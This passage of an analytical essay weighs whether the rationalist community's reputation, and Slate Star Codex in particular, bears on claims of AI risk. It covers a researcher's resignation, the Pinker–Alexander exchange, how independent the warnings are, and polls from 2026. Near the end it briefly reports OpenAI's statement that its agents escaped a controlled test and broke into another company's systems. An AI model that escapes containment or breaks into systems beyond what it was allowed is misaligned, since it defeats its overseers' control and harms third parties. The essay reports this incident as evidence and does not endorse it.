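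If this is right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and they have a reason to check his other claims about the affair. But it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since people hire publicists to promote both true and false stories.

The critics had organised support too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X), identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Each became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, and Johnston concluded that the charge of running a messaging campaign applied as much to the accusers as to their targets. Some busy critics had no known ties to the industry. Johnston runs a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies.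 The study looked for accounts that were already taking part, so the count doesn't measure their share of the whole conversation.

The attacks Johnston describes include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and connecting AI safety with the "woke left". The second attack is nearly the opposite of what critics had been saying about Slate Star Codex since 2013. The firms Johnston names include Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political groups involved. In 2021 the Times cited the firm's two founders as examples of powerful people who followed the blog.

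Thayer's theory and Musk's remark are complaints about money and party politics. Neither depends on anything Alexander wrote, and Thayer and Musk would presumably have made them even if Slate Star Codex had never existed.

### A sex cult and an older history

In an essay of 23 October, SE Gyges revived a charge older than the blog. In 2009, Yudkowsky was already answering people who called him a cult leader. To support the description "sex cult", Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who used the phrase in September to explain why people in the industry don't take the rationalists very seriously. In the same exchange, Roon called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century". Gyges says it is very common in the industry to hold both opinions.

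Roon's two remarks can both be sincere, because a person can dislike how a group lives and still think its best-known member has something important to say about machines. Gyges wants readers to conclude instead that a group like this should not make policy, and then shows how much influence Yudkowsky has had. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building artificial general intelligence and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Because Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a race, that influence is a better reason to doubt his strategic judgment than anything about his private life.

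Gyges's essay also cites a 2023 Time article in which Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk from large AI training runs. Readers can judge that proposal without knowing who his friends are, but they do need an opinion about AI. The proposal would be monstrous if the danger from AI were small, and might be defensible if AI were very likely to kill everyone. Gyges bases this argument on Yudkowsky and doesn't use Slate Star Codex or race to make it.

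Duncan does name the blog. The essay grew out of a message from a relative, a hospital doctor, whose colleague had had a panic attack about AI and was wondering whether to have children. Duncan wanted to explain to people far from Silicon Valley who was warning about AI. Two days after the essay appeared, the Chinese technology site Huxiu published a translation, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026).

In a section on Yudkowsky's "apostles", Duncan describes Alexander as the main reason the community grew, because he is funny, mild and happy to hear objections. In Duncan's account, a newcomer who would never listen to a prediction of extinction could come for an article on antidepressants, notice how carefully these people reason, and gradually learn what they fear most. This is a charge of *leading*, but toward fear of AI rather than neoreaction. It is plausible for some readers but misleading about the typical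 one, since Alexander only occasionally blogged about AI.

Duncan then uses Curtis Yarvin as another way into the subject. The quotations on autocracy, including a 2008 call to liquidate democracy, the constitution and the rule of law, are Yarvin's. His link to the rationalists is Peter Thiel, who funded both him and Yudkowsky's institute. But according to Huxiu's summary of Duncan's account, Thiel has since placed AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, in the legion of the Antichrist. By 2026, Yarvin's best-known patron opposed the people who wanted to restrain AI, and Yarvin's opinions are a poor guide to how those people would use power over it.

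### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, the psychologist who had defended him against the Times in 2020, to a public debate. He wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another post he accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that people feared AI only because they were male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy.

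In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate because he thought such events reward clever insults, force a complicated question into two sides and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any offence, called Alexander's integrity "inspiring", and said he had never called Alexander names. He still thought most of the scenarios were preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. This answers the complaint about Pinker's own words better than the complaint about what he passed on from others.

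Alexander had once given similar advice. In a passage collected on the quotations page *Steven Pinker*, he told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect didn't matter. He described Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and said readers should keep the good ones and reject the rest. But in his October reply, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels.

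Most of what followed was about machines. Alexander's best new evidence was Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022 the two had joined an argument about why GPT-3 failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Alexander expected larger models to solve them, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would "improve exponentially". Later models solved such problems easily. Citing this record is fair because the old predictions concern the same subject as the new ones. It weakens Pinker's case on how capable machines will become, but has much less bearing on whether capable machines would be dangerous.

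They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks of it as a set of mechanisms, each good at certain problems. Alexander pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, birds and primates. It appears across generations of AI too, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. Part of the pattern in AI arises because each generation gets more computing power and more training in nearly everything. That doesn't weaken Alexander's case much, because it requires only that later models will surpass people at most things, whether one underlying quality is responsible or several.

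Pinker (2026) answered at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The essay begins with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and remarks that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. The remark could mislead a hurried reader, because in the scenario machines overtake people at AI research in 2027 and the killing comes in 2030. Pinker does add that the authors' median dates were later.

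In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the critic Hollis Robbins (2026) writes in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and awards Pinker a point for dismissing such probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that nobody can calculate them from past cases, and a range from one in five to one in three shows how imprecise even one person's estimate is. But someone who thinks the danger is too small to justify strict rules is also relying on an estimate, even if they don't state it. Stating a number at least lets other people see the disagreement and ask what would change the estimate.

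The old political charges do not appear in Pinker's open letter, in the attacks that Alexander accused him of spreading, or among the topics in Robbins's tally, which range from machine suffering to legal liability. When Pinker mentions Slate Star Codex in November, he compliments Alexander as the "blogger extraordinaire" behind it. But Pinker was unlikely to press charges of racism, because he had defended Alexander and because hundreds of linguists had accused Pinker himself, in a 2020 letter, of playing down racial injustice. His case shows that a determined sceptic can do without the charges, but it is weak evidence of how other sceptics reason.

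Pinker had been harsher about the rationalists in 2023. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes him as saying that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. In his account, they start with a few assumptions, add one doubtful step after another, and reach a conclusion that is far from plausible. He called this an occupational hazard of a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower".

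That is a criticism of a group, but unlike the fact that somebody lives in a group house, it helps readers find weak steps in an argument. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only about 33% likely. Readers can go through the case for AI risk and count the steps. Defenders usually reply that several different routes lead to disaster, so one chain can fail without affecting the others. Readers can check that claim too.

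The remarks come from an email exchange that the writer Richard Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Hanania's presence at Lighthaven had embarrassed some effective altruists. If contact with him discredits the people who fear AI, it should also discredit Pinker, their most prominent opponent.

### The argument from reputation

The argument that Slate Star Codex gives people a reason to ignore AI risk depends on five premises. First, the people warning about AI come from the rationalist community or got their fear from it. Second, that community, and the blog in particular, gave racist and reactionary ideas a respectful hearing. Third, people do this because their judgment is poor or their motives are bad. Fourth, the same fault affects what they say about AI. Fifth, nobody else has good reasons to fear AI.

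Many of the best-known people who warn about AI do come from the rationalist community, so the argument starts from a true premise. The respectful hearing is also documented, at least in the blog's comments and the Culture War thread. But a charge against the blog's host weakens each time someone extends it, first to his readers, then to their friends, and finally to a researcher at Anthropic who may never have read him.

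Whether giving someone a hearing shows poor judgment depends on the case. Alexander's reliance on Richard Lynn's figures fairly counts against him, because he built an argument on data with serious known faults. He may have let neoreactionaries comment because he believed in open debate, because he liked their company, or both, and neither reason is a mistake about evidence.

Extending the criticism from race to AI is harder to justify. Someone who trusted weak measurements of national IQ might also trust weak measurements of progress in AI, so some of the doubt carries over. But readers can judge how well rationalists reason about AI from what they have said about AI. They expected powerful machines when the idea sounded absurd, and those machines now exist. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) replies that the crackpots looked prescient because the technology improved, not because they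 had become more persuasive. Duncan adds that plenty of people in 1995 correctly predicted an enormous internet but wrongly predicted that it would improve democracy. That is a good reason not to trust rationalists' forecasts of catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on their views about race.

Duncan wrote this second essay partly to answer readers who had called the first one a long personal attack. It separates two claims that the first essay had seemed to treat as one. One claim is that rationalists are the right people to keep AI safe. Duncan argues that examining the record of anyone who asks for a position of trust is a "reference check". The rationalists' record includes an admission by the community's main training organisation that it had lent legitimacy to a man facing credible allegations of abusing two former partners. The other claim is that AI will probably kill everyone. Duncan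 rejects it on different grounds, calling the probabilities "vibes with a percent sign" and comparing extinction by AI to a planet-killing asteroid, which deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to organise a civilisation around.

This is the most defensible use of reputation in the dispute, because it is limited to a question that reputation can help answer. Duncan supports it with arithmetic. An engineer who works closely with 150 people in each job, and changes jobs every two to four years, might have 600 colleagues after a decade. If each of them has 600 more, the total is 360,000, roughly the number of engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Any two of these engineers are therefore about two introductions apart, and an evaluator chosen from the same pool may be judging the work of a friend, former colleague or partner.

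Duncan admits that the calculation ignores overlap, which makes the true reach across the region smaller and a small scene within it more closely connected. The calculation also proves too much, because similar sums would apply to surgeons in one city or engineers in one branch of aviation. Those fields still manage useful inspections, partly by making people declare their interests and keeping them away from cases in which they have one. According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan recommends much the same for AI: compulsory disclosure, independent replication and oversight from outside the circle. These measures would be sensible regardless of how admirable rationalists are.

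Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a laboratory has lost control of one of its systems. A researcher there reports that it has, and the reader thinks such a report is three times as likely if control has been lost as if it hasn't. The odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. If an outside check then shows that this researcher raises the alarm whatever happens, the estimate returns to 10%.

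Next, an engineer with no connection to the researcher examines the laboratory's records and reports the same thing. If the reader also considers this report three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the estimate goes back up to 25%. A reader who stayed at 10% because the first person to raise the alarm was disreputable would be making a mistake. Distrusting the researcher for a bad reason would also be a mistake, because two reliable and independent reports would bring the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

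### How independent are the witnesses?

Coxon is not very independent of the older literature. ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, about a decade before he resigned, so he may have gone into the laboratories expecting to be frightened. But he saw firsthand what his colleagues believed and how the two companies behaved, which he could not have learned from a book. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who had never been among the loudest critics. He also gave up his equity, which is good evidence that he meant what he said.

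Hubinger's agreement adds less than it seems to, because he worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. If he and Coxon both learned to expect catastrophe from the same small body of writing, their fears are not independent evidence.

In October, Alexander (2026) responded to the suspicion of a corporate conspiracy in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He pointed out that the heads of the AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. This is a strong reply to the claim that the warnings are advertising. But it makes the question of independence more pressing, because rationalists and transhumanists were among the few people discussing the danger in those years, and Altman has said how much he owed to Yudkowsky.

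His better evidence comes from outside the companies. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This survey, like the one Field cited, came from AI Impacts, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. But there are again too many respondents for them all to belong to one small circle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also came to see AI as dangerous only late in long careers that gave them good reason to hope it wasn't.

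Some evidence of AI risk hardly depends on who is giving the warning. OpenAI has said that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and broke into another company's systems, and a company has little to gain from inventing that. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Scientific American), Hall (2026) reports that security experts thought incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. These experts, who are about as far from the rationalists as anyone in the dispute, support the claims that the systems are hard to control and that outsiders should inspect them, but not the claim that humanity is likely to die.

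### What the polls measured

Americans were already worried about AI before Coxon resigned. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought it could threaten humanity's future. In mid-September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported almost the same figure. The questions were different, so comparing the polls can't show whether opinion had changed, but the 2023 result makes it hard to argue that the fear was new.

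Journalists described the later result differently. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cited Politico as the source of what was probably the same poll. A person can see a moderate risk in something without being terrified of it.

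Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of a national sample of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". The word "potentially" makes it easy to agree. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The survey also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

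*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters/Ipsos had asked the question periodically since March. The poll's margin of error was three points, but the margin for a difference between two polls of that size is about four, so the rise may be chance. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

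People probably did start thinking about the subject more. Johnston cites a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that AI's salience to the public grew more in one week that month than over the previous year.

None of these published results shows whether respondents had heard of Slate Star Codex, the rationalists or the campaign against Coxon. The polls also came while both the warning and the attacks were in the news, so any change would combine their effects. They came too early to reflect Gyges's essay. At most, they show that the attacks did not stop a large majority from taking the danger seriously, though the majority might have been larger without the attacks.

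The party breakdown is more informative. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. A charge of racism and sympathy for autocracy should do the most damage among Democrats, who are most likely to be repelled by it, yet they were the most worried about AI. Attacks on AI safety as a left-wing cause should work best on Republicans, who were the least worried. But President Trump had also called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and his supporters are more likely to have heard that than anything about Coxon's funders. The figures can't separate the effect of his remark from that of the attacks.
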